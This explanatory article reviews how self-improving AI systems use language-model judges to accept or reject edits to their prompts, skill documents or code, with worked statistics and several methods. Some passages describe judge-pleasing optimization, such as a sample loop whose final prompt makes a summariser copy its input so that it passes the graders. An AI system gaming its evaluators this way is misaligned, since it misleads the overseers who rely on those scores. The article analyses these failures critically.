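# Reliability of language models as judges of candidate edits in self-improving systems

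## How a self-improving system chooses among its own edits

A self-improving AI system is a program, built around a language model, that changes parts of itself to do its job better. Some of these systems retrain the model. Others leave the model unchanged and edit the text and software around it: the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every request), the notes the system keeps, the tools it can call, and the code that connects these. In their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this surrounding layer the scaffold and observe that changing it is usually faster and easier to undo than retraining.

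A self-improving system needs a way to choose which edits to keep. Its designers can have a person choose, or they can use tests with known answers. When neither is available, they can use a language model, and the system then keeps whichever edits that model prefers. Each adopted edit is the base for the next one, so a poor choice also affects later rounds.

### One round of the loop

Suppose an online shop answers its customers' emails with a language model. The prompt tells the model to be polite and brief and to follow the shop's returns policy, but the assistant keeps promising refunds on orders older than the 30-day limit. One round of self-improvement would run like this:

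1. The round starts from the current version, here the prompt in use, together with a record of the emails that went wrong.
2. A language model called the proposer reads both and drafts one or more candidate edits, that is, changes that the system has not yet adopted. One candidate adds a sentence: ask for the order number and check the purchase date before discussing a refund.
3. The system answers a fixed set of 40 old emails twice, once under each prompt.
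4. A judge, which may be a different language model or the same one under other instructions, reads the replies and scores them, or takes them in pairs and picks the better of each pair.
5. The gate, the rule that finally accepts or rejects an edit, turns those verdicts into a decision. A simple gate accepts if the new prompt has the higher average score.
6. If the gate accepts, the edited prompt goes into use and the next round starts from it. Otherwise the old prompt stays.

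Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, write the usual gate as a formula. For a current version S, an edit e and a validation set D (the test cases that the gate scores), the gate accepts exactly when

J_D(S + e) > J_D(S),

where J_D is the share of the cases in D that the system solves. In their account, researchers have put almost all of their effort into better proposers and have left this rule as it was.

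A loop can edit more than the prompt. Wang and colleagues work on a skill document, a lasting text that holds an agent's workflow, tool-use rules and decision logic. In the shop, that might be a written procedure for damaged parcels. A code edit could change how the assistant looks up orders. The gate can be much the same in each case. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which describes a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices, applies a single rule to edits of model weights, prompts, tool descriptions, memory and runtime settings. Each edit targets one group of failures, and the gate accepts it if that group's score rises and no other group's score falls by more than 1%.

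A self-improving system doesn't need a model as judge if a program can check the results, as unit tests do for code. A reply to an annoyed customer has no such test, and many different replies could be right. Older automatic metrics count the words a text shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these counts often miss what makes a text good, while expert ratings catch it but are expensive and hard to scale. A model judge is an attempt to capture some of what experts notice, at lower cost and larger scale.

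Testing edits also takes a lot of work when labels exist. Trying eight candidate edits on 40 emails means producing and grading 320 replies in every round. A judge can rate the replies without a person, or even compare the two prompts using only a few replies or none.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) contrasts a gate that holds the correct answers with a gate that relies on a judge. Without an answer key, the judge must in effect solve each item again before it can grade it. If the items have k possible answers and the judge's own skill is close to the guessing rate of 1/k, its scores are close to random.

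### Two kinds of error, two kinds of score

A gate can go wrong in two directions.

| | The edit improves the system | The edit does not improve the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate adopts it** | Correct acceptance: wrong refund promises stop and the other replies stay good | False acceptance: the assistant now asks everyone for an order number, and replies overall are no better or worse |
| **The gate refuses it** | False rejection: a useful refund rule goes to waste | Correct rejection: the old prompt stays |

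A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection because the bad edit stays in the prompt and shapes the failures that the next proposer reads. A team that stores old versions can roll back, but only after someone notices the damage. A false rejection leaves the system unchanged, and the proposer may well suggest the same idea again.

The share of adopted edits that are false acceptances also depends on how often the proposer drafts real improvements. If 20 of 100 drafts are real improvements, and the gate accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest, it adopts 16 good edits and 16 that bring no improvement. Half of the adopted edits are then errors, even though the gate judges 80% of drafts correctly, because most of the drafts are not improvements.

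Whether an edit "improves the system" is a statement about the true score: how well the system does what its designers want, over all the requests that it will meet. The gate works from a measured score. Ren and colleagues define an agent's performance after t rounds as

m_t = E[Φ(x, τ)],

an average over tasks x and over the runs τ that the agent produces on them, with Φ as the evaluator that grades each run. To get the true score, let x range over all future requests and let Φ be what the designers actually care about. To get the measured score, put in 40 old emails and a judge. That leaves two separate gaps. More emails narrow the first. They do nothing for the second, and Ren and colleagues warn that a system may learn to please the judge's quirks at the expense of the real goal.

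The gap from sampling alone can be large. Wang and colleagues studied gates that used an exact checker instead of a judge, and still found edits that were "lucky rather than better". Part of the reason is the optimizer's curse. If ten equally good edits each get a noisy score, the one with the top score looks better than it is. The average also hides losses. An edit that fixes eleven cases and breaks ten raises the score by one case, and the simple gate accepts it. Across five benchmarks, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the cases that were already solved.

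A small gate can also miss real progress. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), revisions to a written guide for a judge had to pass a fixed gate of 36 cases. From the first version to the fourth, accuracy on those cases rose from 52.8% to 58.3%, a gain of two cases. Accuracy on the full evaluation set, whose labels were not used in the revisions, rose from 50.8% to 58.6%. The second version gained no cases in accuracy at the gate, although it was more than three points better on the full set. A rule requiring higher accuracy on the 36 cases would have rejected that version, but it passed because the gate used a separate score, which did rise.

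### From labelled benchmarks to model judges

The idea of a machine that vets its own changes is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it through EURISKO and the Gödel Machine. EURISKO, a program of the 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb and relied heavily on its user to remove the bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, adopts a change only after proving that the change raises its expected future reward. No one can offer such a proof for a sentence in a prompt, so later systems measured the effects of their changes instead.

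Early systems chose among edits using labelled data. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had one model propose instructions from a few worked examples. They scored each instruction by how often a model following it gave the known right answer. Scoring every candidate on every example took too much compute, so they tested all candidates on a small subset first and then tested only the promising ones further. The selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one test suite. Repeating the search added little, since the top instruction tended to stay the same.

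In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), at each step the proposer received earlier prompts with their accuracies, in ascending order of accuracy, and wrote up to eight new ones. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) kept a population of prompts. It drew two at random, compared their scores, and overwrote the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. It also evolved the instructions for making the alterations. It did not evolve the measure of success, and each prompt's fitness came from a batch of 100 questions with known answers.

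The use of models as judges came from a different line of work, the comparison of chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank chat assistants on open-ended questions that had no reference answers. Human rating was slow and expensive, so they used strong models instead. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They also found biases, including one towards whichever answer came first and possibly one towards the judge's own writing. The 80% figure has since made model judges in general more credible, but it comes from comparing finished answers to a given question and does not measure how well judges choose between prompts.

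The survey by Ren and colleagues describes a generic loop for current systems, which runs the agent, collects a signal (success or failure, cost, or a written critique), optionally filters that signal, updates the scaffold and repeats. Either a test suite or a judge can supply the signal. DEEVO, a prompt-evolution system in the survey, has models debate each other and uses the win rates as fitness when no numerical score is available.

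OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide for developers, includes code for a complete self-improvement loop. The agent summarises sections of a document written for drug regulators, and four graders score each summary between 0 and 1. The first checks that the summary keeps the chemical names, the second that its length is near 100 words, and the third that its wording stays close to the source. The fourth is a language model with a written scoring guide. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or if the average score reaches 0.85. If it fails, a proposer rewrites the prompt and the agent tries again, up to three times per section.

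In the published sample run, the original prompt averaged 0.805 on the first section and failed. Its second rewrite averaged 0.762 and passed, because enough individual graders' scores cleared their thresholds. The gate could replace the original with a prompt that had a lower average because it checks only whether the latest attempt is good enough and never compares the two.

The final prompt from the run instructs a summarising assistant not to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret", and to produce output identical in content and structure to the input. Such output can satisfy graders that reward preserved detail, but it is not a useful summary. OpenAI presents the run as a success, though also as a simplified example, and advises developers to have a human approve new prompts in real use.

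### Why an edit is harder to judge than an answer

An edit to a prompt affects every later request, so its value is the average change it makes across all of them. The text of the edit does not show those effects, whereas a judge comparing two answers to one question has everything it needs to compare on the page. Zhou and colleagues similarly defined the best instruction as the one with the highest expected score over possible inputs, and they added that one can measure an instruction's quality only by running it.

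Reading an edit is a weak substitute for testing it. Yang and colleagues tested two familiar phrases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L model. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% correct answers. A longer version, which asks the model to work step by step to be sure of the right answer, gave 58.8%. Few readers would have guessed the size or direction of this 13-point gap. The best prompt that Fernando and colleagues found for the same model and problems was little more than the word "SOLUTION", and it gave 83.9%. These results suggest that how sensible a prompt sounds is a poor guide to how well it works, though later models may be less sensitive to wording.

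Test runs help a system judge its edits, but only on the inputs they cover. In OpenAI's run, two of the five rewrites failed on the section the proposer wrote them for. The other three passed, but each scored lower on the next section (from 0.762 to 0.612, 0.915 to 0.684, and 0.920 to 0.737). The final prompt averaged 0.802 over three sections. The loop ran the original prompt on only one section, where it scored 0.805, so it is unclear from the log whether the rewrites improved the prompt.

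Even if the judge makes no mistakes, chance can lead the shop's simple gate to the wrong decision. Suppose the refund sentence fixes one reply in ten and spoils one in twenty, a true gain of five percentage points. On 40 emails, the edit will fix about four replies and spoil about two on average, but both numbers vary by chance. A little more than a quarter of the time, the fixes will not outnumber the spoiled replies, and the gate will reject a good edit. If the two rates are reversed, so that the edit does harm, the gate will still adopt it about 15% of the time. A fallible judge adds its own errors to these.

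An average over a sample also misses any kind of request that the sample lacks. A kind of request that makes up 2% of the shop's mail will be missing from a random set of 40 emails about 45% of the time. For example, people who received their purchase as a gift have no order number. If none of them wrote any of the 40 emails, the new sentence can pass every test and still leave them without a refund.

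## Ways of asking a model to compare candidate edits

A team that uses a model to choose between edits first has to decide whether to show it the edits themselves, the outputs that each version of the system gives on the same inputs, or full records of the system at work.

### What the judge reads

Comparing edits by their text alone takes the least computation, since nobody has to run the system. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) presents SIFT, a method in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Coding agents are programs in which a language model edits files and runs tests to solve programming tasks. SIFT's judge reads the code of two agents and predicts which is more likely to do well, without seeing any task or result.

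A judge that reads an edit can find faults that test scores miss. In one run, the agent with the top score on a 50-task test had a new component for checking its own work. The judge found that a setting left this component switched off, and wrote that it "likely does nothing on default runs". On the full benchmark, the agent did no better than the agent the search had started from.

A judge has to infer behaviour from text, and how much it can infer depends on how the text is presented. Fu and colleagues compared a judge's ranking of 50 agents with the agents' measured accuracy. When the judge saw the original code followed by a list of changes, the rank correlation was 0.40 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). When it saw each agent's complete files, the correlation rose to 0.68, and the cost of a comparison rose from 0.8 to 1.1 cents. A judge comparing prompts may likewise do better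 when it sees both prompts in full than when it sees only the added sentence.

Outputs show what an edit does. The shop's judge would read two replies to the same customer and wouldn't need to guess how the refund sentence affects them. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, base their method on the premise that a prompt's quality shows in its outputs. But outputs don't show how an edit affects inputs outside the sample, and a larger sample doesn't always help. In their tests on one dataset, results improved as the judge saw more questions, up to about three, and then levelled off or fell. They suspect that longer input makes the judge less accurate.

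A record of a whole run also includes the intermediate steps, such as tool calls, errors and retries. It would show whether the shop's assistant looked up the purchase date or guessed it. But it is much longer than a reply, and most of it may be irrelevant to the choice. Fu and colleagues leave judges that inspect such records, or run their own small tests, to future work.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to compare prompts. On multiple-choice questions, the judge reads each prompt's answer and the reasoning behind it. If the answers differ, the judge decides which is correct. If they agree, it picks the better reasoning. In one example, both answers were right, and the judge chose the reasoning it found more concise. That reasoning did come from the more accurate prompt, but concise reasoning does not guarantee accuracy.

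### Scoring one candidate or comparing two

In scoring, the judge reads one output at a time and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 5. The gate then compares the candidates' average marks. Each candidate needs one set of marks, and a team can require a minimum mark before it adopts any edit. The weakness is that the judge must apply the same standard on every call. If it gives most decent replies a 4, the averages barely differ.

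In a pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better of two outputs, so it doesn't need a stable scoring scale. But a win doesn't show that either output is good. The number of pairs also grows quickly, because k candidates form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 candidate prompts.

Wu and colleagues tried selecting prompts by comparison and by average mark, using the same pool of 50 prompts for MS MARCO, a collection of real search-engine questions with human-written answers. Across four types of question and two judge models, comparison found a better prompt in seven of the eight combinations. A model also did the final marking, this time with access to the human answers.

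A comparison can also record how large the difference is. In *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge chooses among five verdicts, from "much better" for one output to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. When the judge could choose only a win or a loss, average accuracy on five datasets fell from 69.3% to 68.4%.

All four methods below rely on pairwise comparison. They differ in which candidates meet and in how the verdicts lead to a choice.

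| Method | Input to the judge | Who meets whom | How verdicts combine | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO) | Outputs on three questions | New prompt against current best | Repeated verdicts on one pair | Last prompt to win |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) | Outputs, with reasoning on multiple-choice tasks | The pairs that look most informative | Count of opponents beaten | Prompt that beats the most others |
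| UPA | Outputs | Child against parent, then finalists against each other | Bradley–Terry model | Strongest finalist |
| SIFT | Complete code | New agent against up to ten strong ones | Bradley–Terry model | Agent with the best test score |

### SPO: the new prompt against the current best

SPO keeps a single best prompt and tries to replace it:

1. The system answers three questions under a simple starting prompt. Nobody supplies correct answers.
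2. The proposer reads the current best prompt with its outputs and writes a new prompt.
3. The system answers the three questions under the new prompt.
4. The judge reads both sets of outputs and picks the better set. SPO asks for four verdicts and randomises the order of the two sets.
5. If the new prompt wins, it becomes the current best. After ten rounds, SPO returns the prompt then in place.

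One round takes eight model calls: one to write the prompt, three to answer the questions and four to judge.

Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on science questions, mathematics, fact-checking, pronoun resolution and navigation puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions and judged the outputs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts. SPO's prompts averaged 66.9 on the held-out questions, compared with 63.8 for the starting prompt, which simply asked the model to think step by step. The best of the five methods that used labels, developed by Yang and colleagues, averaged 66.6. SPO cost $0.15 per dataset, while the label-based methods cost between $2.71 and $13.14.

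These results compare whole systems that wrote different candidates, so the scores don't isolate the effect of replacing labels with a judge. Xiang and colleagues also didn't test a version that accepted new prompts at random. If most of Claude's rewrites were better than the starting prompt, random acceptance might have worked nearly as well as the judge.

The SPO paper's comparison of judges leaves a similar doubt. On the navigation puzzles, SPO scored 97.8 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 95.0 with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But elsewhere the paper attributes the 97.8 to a run in which GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompts, so the gap may come from the model that wrote the prompts rather than the judge.

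Wu and colleagues later compared SPO with their own method on 16 reasoning tasks. SPO's final prompt scored lower than a plain request for step-by-step reasoning on seven of them. They attribute this to SPO discarding the losing prompt immediately after a comparison, which means a wrong verdict can permanently remove a good prompt.

### PDO: spending comparisons where they matter

PDO keeps a pool of prompts and treats choosing among them as a dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying them out and using the best one so far. In the dueling version, each play compares two machines and reveals only which did better. In PDO, the machines are prompts, and each play is a call to the judge to compare two of them.

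Let μ(i, j) be the probability that the judge prefers prompt i's output to prompt j's on a random input. The ideal choice is a Condorcet winner, a prompt i with μ(i, j) > 1/2 for every other prompt j. There may not be one, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. If there isn't one, PDO picks the Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the most opponents.

To decide which pairs to compare, PDO uses Thompson sampling, which makes choices by drawing at random from its current beliefs. If i has beaten j W_ij times and lost W_ji times, the belief about μ(i, j) is the distribution Beta(W_ij + 1, W_ji + 1). After three wins and one loss, this distribution has a mean of 0.67 and is very wide. After 30 wins and ten losses, the mean is 0.74 and the spread is much smaller. Each round has four steps:

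1. PDO keeps the prompts that, on an optimistic reading of the record, could beat the most opponents.
2. For each of these, it draws a value of μ against every opponent and counts how many draws reach 1/2. The prompt with the highest count enters the duel.
3. From the opponents that this prompt has not yet clearly beaten, PDO draws again and picks the one with the highest drawn chance of winning.
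4. The judge compares the two prompts' outputs on a batch of inputs, and PDO updates the record.

PDO therefore often compares strong prompts whose results are uncertain, and uses few calls on prompts that keep losing. For the reasoning tasks, it started with 20 prompts and ran 30 rounds of 25 duels, or 750 verdicts. Comparing all 190 pairs 25 times each would have taken 4,750 verdicts. After rounds 10 and 20, PDO replaced the ten weakest prompts with new variants of the leading prompts.

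Wu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B both to write the prompts and to judge them. On 13 of the 16 tasks, PDO's choice was the most accurate among the methods without labels. They then chose from the same pools again, this time taking the prompt with the highest accuracy on labelled development questions. Because the candidates were the same, this experiment best isolates how much accuracy is lost by using a judge instead of labels, among the experiments on these four methods. The label-based choice did better on at least 12 tasks, usually by less than four percentage points. The largest gap was on a task about geometric shapes, where Llama's verdicts on conflicting answers were little better than chance. The label-based choice had 71.2% accuracy on that task, and the judge's choice had 59.8%.

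Wu and colleagues also tried giving less weight to verdicts on reasoning, which were less reliable than verdicts on answers. The preferred prompt received 0.7 of a win instead of a full win, and the other received 0.3. On several tasks, this led PDO to better prompts.

The PDO experiments on MS MARCO compared Thompson sampling with duels between randomly chosen pairs of prompts. After 15 rounds, the leading prompt scored between 0.04 and 0.13 points higher under Thompson sampling, on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge picked the winner in both versions, so this difference measures the benefit of choosing pairs well. The closest comparison to picking a prompt at random is the median score of all the prompts that PDO generated. PDO's leading prompt passed this median within a few rounds on all four types of question.

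Llama also gave the final marks on MS MARCO, which could favour prompts that Llama had chosen. Wu and colleagues had four other models re-mark answers from ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts for one type of question. All four still scored PDO higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Wu and colleagues also report that ten rounds of PDO took three to four and a half minutes, while SPO's usual 20 rounds took six to seven and a half.

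### From verdicts to a ranking: the Bradley–Terry model

Counting beaten opponents ignores how clearly a prompt won. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, gives each candidate i a positive strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

A candidate with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons in three. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. A standard procedure starts with all strengths at 1 and repeatedly applies

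new θ_i = W_i / Σ_j [N_ij / (θ_i + θ_j)],

where W_i is the number of comparisons that i has won and N_ij is the number between i and j.

Suppose the online shop has three prompts. A is the current one, B adds the sentence asking for an order number, and C adds that sentence with an exception for gifts. The judge compares each pair on ten emails. B beats A 8–2, C beats B 6–4, and C beats A 7–3, so A has 5 wins, B has 12 and C has 13. In the first step, A's strength becomes 5 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 0.5, B's becomes 1.2 and C's becomes 1.3. After further steps, the strengths settle at about 0.43, 1.19 and 1.38.

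| Pair | Judge's verdicts | Win rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 8 of 10 for B | 74% |
| C against B | 6 of 10 for C | 54% |
| C against A | 7 of 10 for C | 76% |

The model ranks C first, then B, then A. It moves each win rate towards what the other two results imply. C's lead over B is slight, and the evidence for it is weak, because a fair coin would give C six or more wins out of ten 38% of the time.

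When every pair is compared equally often, counting wins gives the same order as Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry is more useful when the numbers differ. If the judge had never compared C with A, B would have 12 wins in 20 comparisons and C would have six in ten, so both would have a win rate of 60%. Bradley–Terry would still put C first, with strengths in the ratio 1 : 4 : 6 for A, B and C, because C's wins all came against B, while most of B's came against A, the weakest edit. It would also predict that C beats A 86% of the time.

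If a candidate has never lost a comparison, the fit pushes its estimated strength towards infinity. SIFT prevents this by adding a small number of imaginary wins in both directions to every pair. A single strength score per candidate also can't show that an edit helps with some tasks and hurts others, a limit that Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

The strengths describe the judge's preferences, so more comparisons can't correct a bias such as a liking for long replies.

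### UPA: child prompts against their parents

UPA explores several lines of revision at once. Its prompts form a tree, with the starting prompt at the root and each rewrite as a child of the prompt it came from. The search repeats four steps:

1. UPA walks down from the root towards branches that have done well, with a bonus for rarely visited branches and a penalty for prompts that resemble their siblings. It stops at a prompt with fewer than three children.
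2. The proposer reads this prompt and its outputs on five questions, then writes one child.
3. The judge compares the child's outputs with the parent's on five questions and reads each pair in both orders.
4. UPA credits the result to the child and all its ancestors, which guides the next walk.

After 100 repetitions, most pairs of prompts have never been compared directly. UPA links them through the Bradley–Terry model, in which odds multiply along a path of comparisons. If a child beats its parent 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If a grandchild beats the child equally often, its odds against the first prompt are 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of winning. Estimation errors also add up along the path, so UPA lowers the scores of candidates whose records are uncertain. It keeps the best five and has the judge compare every pair of them on ten questions. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model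 to these new verdicts and returns the strongest prompt.

Peng and colleagues tested UPA on the same five datasets as Xiang and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and the larger GPT-4o as proposer. UPA's prompts averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.3% for SPO with the same models and 66.6% for the best label-based method. UPA cost $1.41 per dataset, compared with $0.12 for SPO and $4.51 for that label-based method. The scores for SPO and the label-based method come from the earlier paper, not from a side-by-side run.

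There is no random-choice baseline here either, but results with other selection rules show how much the final step matters. When Peng and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest win rate over its own parent, the average fell to 64.7%, less than one point above the starting prompt. This rule can select a mediocre prompt because its parent was poor.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini as the judge with GPT-4o or Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while the cost with GPT-4o as proposer rose to $5.51 or $6.77. UPA's prompts helped less when stronger models used them. With GPT-5 answering the questions, they averaged 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for the starting prompt.

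### SIFT: ranking agents that rewrite their own code

In SIFT the judge guides the search, and tests make the final choice:

1. SIFT picks a parent from its archive of agents. It favours those that rank high with the judge and in tests, and discounts those it has already picked often. With the default weights, each place lower in either ranking divides an agent's chance by about 2.7.
2. A model studies the parent's failures and rewrites its code. The resulting child must pass a quick check on four tasks.
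3. The judge compares the child's code with that of up to ten strong agents, one at a time.
4. SIFT refits the Bradley–Terry model to all verdicts so far.
5. The child joins a queue for a 50-task test. While it waits, it borrows its parent's test score and can already have children of its own.

The judge speeds up the process, but at the end SIFT returns the agent with the best test score. Ten comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost about $0.44, while a 50-task test costs about $6 and takes far longer.

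Fu and colleagues ran SIFT on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks in six languages. The agent used o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, and solved 14.2% of the tasks at the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier method that selects by test results alone, reached 30.7%. SIFT reached 29.8% without a judge, 31.6% with GPT-5-mini as judge, and 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as judge. Three further runs with o3-mini ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The four-task gap between no judge and GPT-5-mini could easily be chance.

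SIFT solved 31.1% of the tasks with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the agent. The best earlier method solved 30.5%, or one or two tasks fewer. SIFT's whole search cost $34.30, including $4.10 for the judge.

The judge made a larger difference on Terminal-Bench, whose 89 tasks involve long jobs on a command line. Fu and colleagues tested the selected agents three times on the full set:

| How the agent was selected | Solved in the 50-task test | Average on all 89 tasks |
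|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 29.2% |
| Judge's favourite | 18 | 36.7% |
| Best test score in the same search | 19 | 28.1% |
| Best test score in a search without a judge | 19 | 29.2% |

On the full set, the judge's preferred agent beat the agents with the best test scores by 8.6 and 7.5 percentage points, so those agents had apparently been lucky on the earlier tests. SIFT normally returns the agent with the best test score, so it would not have returned the judge's choice. However, each condition had only one search, and no search picked its agents at random. The control without a judge still used labelled tests, so it shows what a judge can add to labels but not how well SIFT would work with a judge alone.

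Fu and colleagues also caution that the judge in their strongest runs was a stronger model than the one inside the agent, so SIFT isn't purely a system judging its own improvements. This is also true of their weaker judges. GPT-5-mini judged agents built on o3-mini, and on Terminal-Bench GPT-5 judged agents built on GPT-5-mini. They leave open whether an agent's own model could serve as the judge.

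## How often the judge picks the better edit

A judge helps a self-improving system only if it tends to prefer the edits that raise the true score. To measure how often it does, researchers take edits whose effects they know from labelled tests, hide the labels and ask the judge to choose the better edit. They then compare its choices with the measured effects.

### Measuring selection accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in PDO, their method of choosing prompts through duels. For each task, they fixed a pool of 20 prompts of known accuracy. They ran the duels once with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and once with an "oracle" that always chose the more accurate prompt. After each round, they recorded how the leading prompt ranked in the pool by accuracy.

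With the oracle as judge, the best prompt was in the lead by round 4. With Llama as judge, the leading prompt reached rank 2 on one task and about rank 2.5 on another. On the geometric shapes task, it stayed around ranks 6 to 8 no matter how long the duels continued. A prompt drawn at random would have an average rank of 10.5, so Llama's verdicts on shapes carried some information, but not enough to find the best prompts.

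The simplest measure of selection accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better edit, where guessing gives 50%. Many studies instead report a rank correlation, which can be converted to this share if scores and effects roughly follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations of 0.40 and 0.68 that Fu and colleagues found for SIFT's judge correspond to about 64% and 75% of pairs in the right order. Those figures include pairs in which one edit is much better than the other. A judge will do worse on two edits of nearly equal value, though a mistake there also matters less.

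The measured effects of edits are estimates, so they can rank the worse edit first. Suppose a labelled test puts the better of two edits ahead 90% of the time, and a judge picks it 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. The test and the judge will agree in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases, so the judge will appear slightly less accurate than it is. Small samples add uncertainty. If a judge is right on 30 of 50 labelled pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 73%.

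Because averages hide the cases an edit breaks, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends that evaluations of prompt optimizers count those cases separately from the ones it fixes. A team could also use these counts to check whether its judge notices the fixed cases but misses the broken ones.

### Why agreement with human ratings is a weaker test

Developers more often test a judge by checking whether it agrees with people about finished answers than by checking whether it picks the better edit. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, models and experts marked whether answers met each item on a checklist. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts, and 0.59 between one expert and another. This is a good reason to let o4-mini grade answers, but much weaker evidence that it could choose the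 better of two prompts.

A judge can agree with people by recognising which questions are easy, yet still be poor at choosing between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. But choosing the answer the judge scored highest for each question gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

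Much of the overall correlation came from differences between questions. The correlation among answers to the same question was only 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores in 67% of the pairs. In a separate test with two answers per question, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

The same problem would affect the shop, because both prompts answer the same emails. A judge that marks replies to easy emails high and replies to difficult ones low may agree well with the staff, but it gives both prompts the same average.

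Another problem is that a typical set of answers contains many clear cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well judges decide whether answers are accurate. With a basic prompt, they were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous items, which made up about 8% of the verdicts and 88% of the errors. Two prompts that differ by one sentence often produce similar replies, so a gate's comparisons probably include a much larger share of hard cases than a general test does. The 80% agreement with human preferences that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is therefore probably too high an estimate for edits.

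### Judging answers without an answer key

*Competence, Not Accuracy* models a judge that has no answer key and must solve each question itself. The judge approves only answers that match its own solution, so its ability to solve the questions limits how well it can grade them.

Let c be the chance that the judge's own solution is right, and let k be the number of possible answers. The judge approves a right answer with probability c. It approves a wrong answer only when its own solution gives the same wrong answer. The judge's errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong answers, so this happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

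The study measures the judge by its AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a judge that only approves or rejects, the AUC is ½(1 + approval rate for right answers − approval rate for wrong ones), so

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four options and c = 0.7, the AUC is 0.8. With c = 1/4, the judge's solutions are no better than guesses, and the AUC is 0.5. When answers are free text and k is very large, the formula becomes (1 + c)/2.

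Real judges should have a lower AUC than the formula predicts, because random variation in their scores lowers it, as does a tendency to make the same mistakes as the model under review. If the judge approves wrong answers at a rate ρ, the AUC is ½(1 + c − ρ). Two models with similar training may choose the same wrong option so often that ρ exceeds c, and the judge then favours wrong answers. The study therefore treats c > 1/k as necessary but not sufficient for a useful judge.

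To test the model, the researchers used SkillOpt, an optimizer that rewrites a skill document for an agent, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the agent. A gate with access to the correct answers made every decision. Claude Sonnet scored the agent's answers in parallel, but its scores did not affect the run. The researchers also had Sonnet answer the questions itself, to estimate c.

| Task | Answers scored | Possible answers | Sonnet's own accuracy | Upper limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
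|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 210 | 5 | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | 360 | Unlimited | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 4 | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |

The AUCs for mathematics and factual questions compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Comparing answers to different questions as well would raise the AUC for factual questions to 0.855, because Sonnet also gave higher scores to answers to easier questions. GPQA-Diamond had only one answer per question, so its AUC of 0.735 may be inflated for the same reason.

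The results fit the model but are a weak test of it, because a judge that performs poorly for any reason will stay under an upper limit. As the judge, Haiku stayed under the limit on factual questions (0.634 against 0.817) but exceeded it on GPQA-Diamond (0.794 against 0.694). The study's two possible explanations are that easy questions inflated the measured value and that Haiku is better at grading answers than at solving questions.

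The researchers repeated the measurements with four judges from other developers. On mathematics, these judges solved between 8% and 21% of the questions, and their AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved between 33% and 80%, and their AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. The general pattern was the same, but four of the twelve combinations of judge and task exceeded the formula's limit. These AUCs mix different questions, which could account for most of the excess. Even so, the evidence for a link between solving and judging is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

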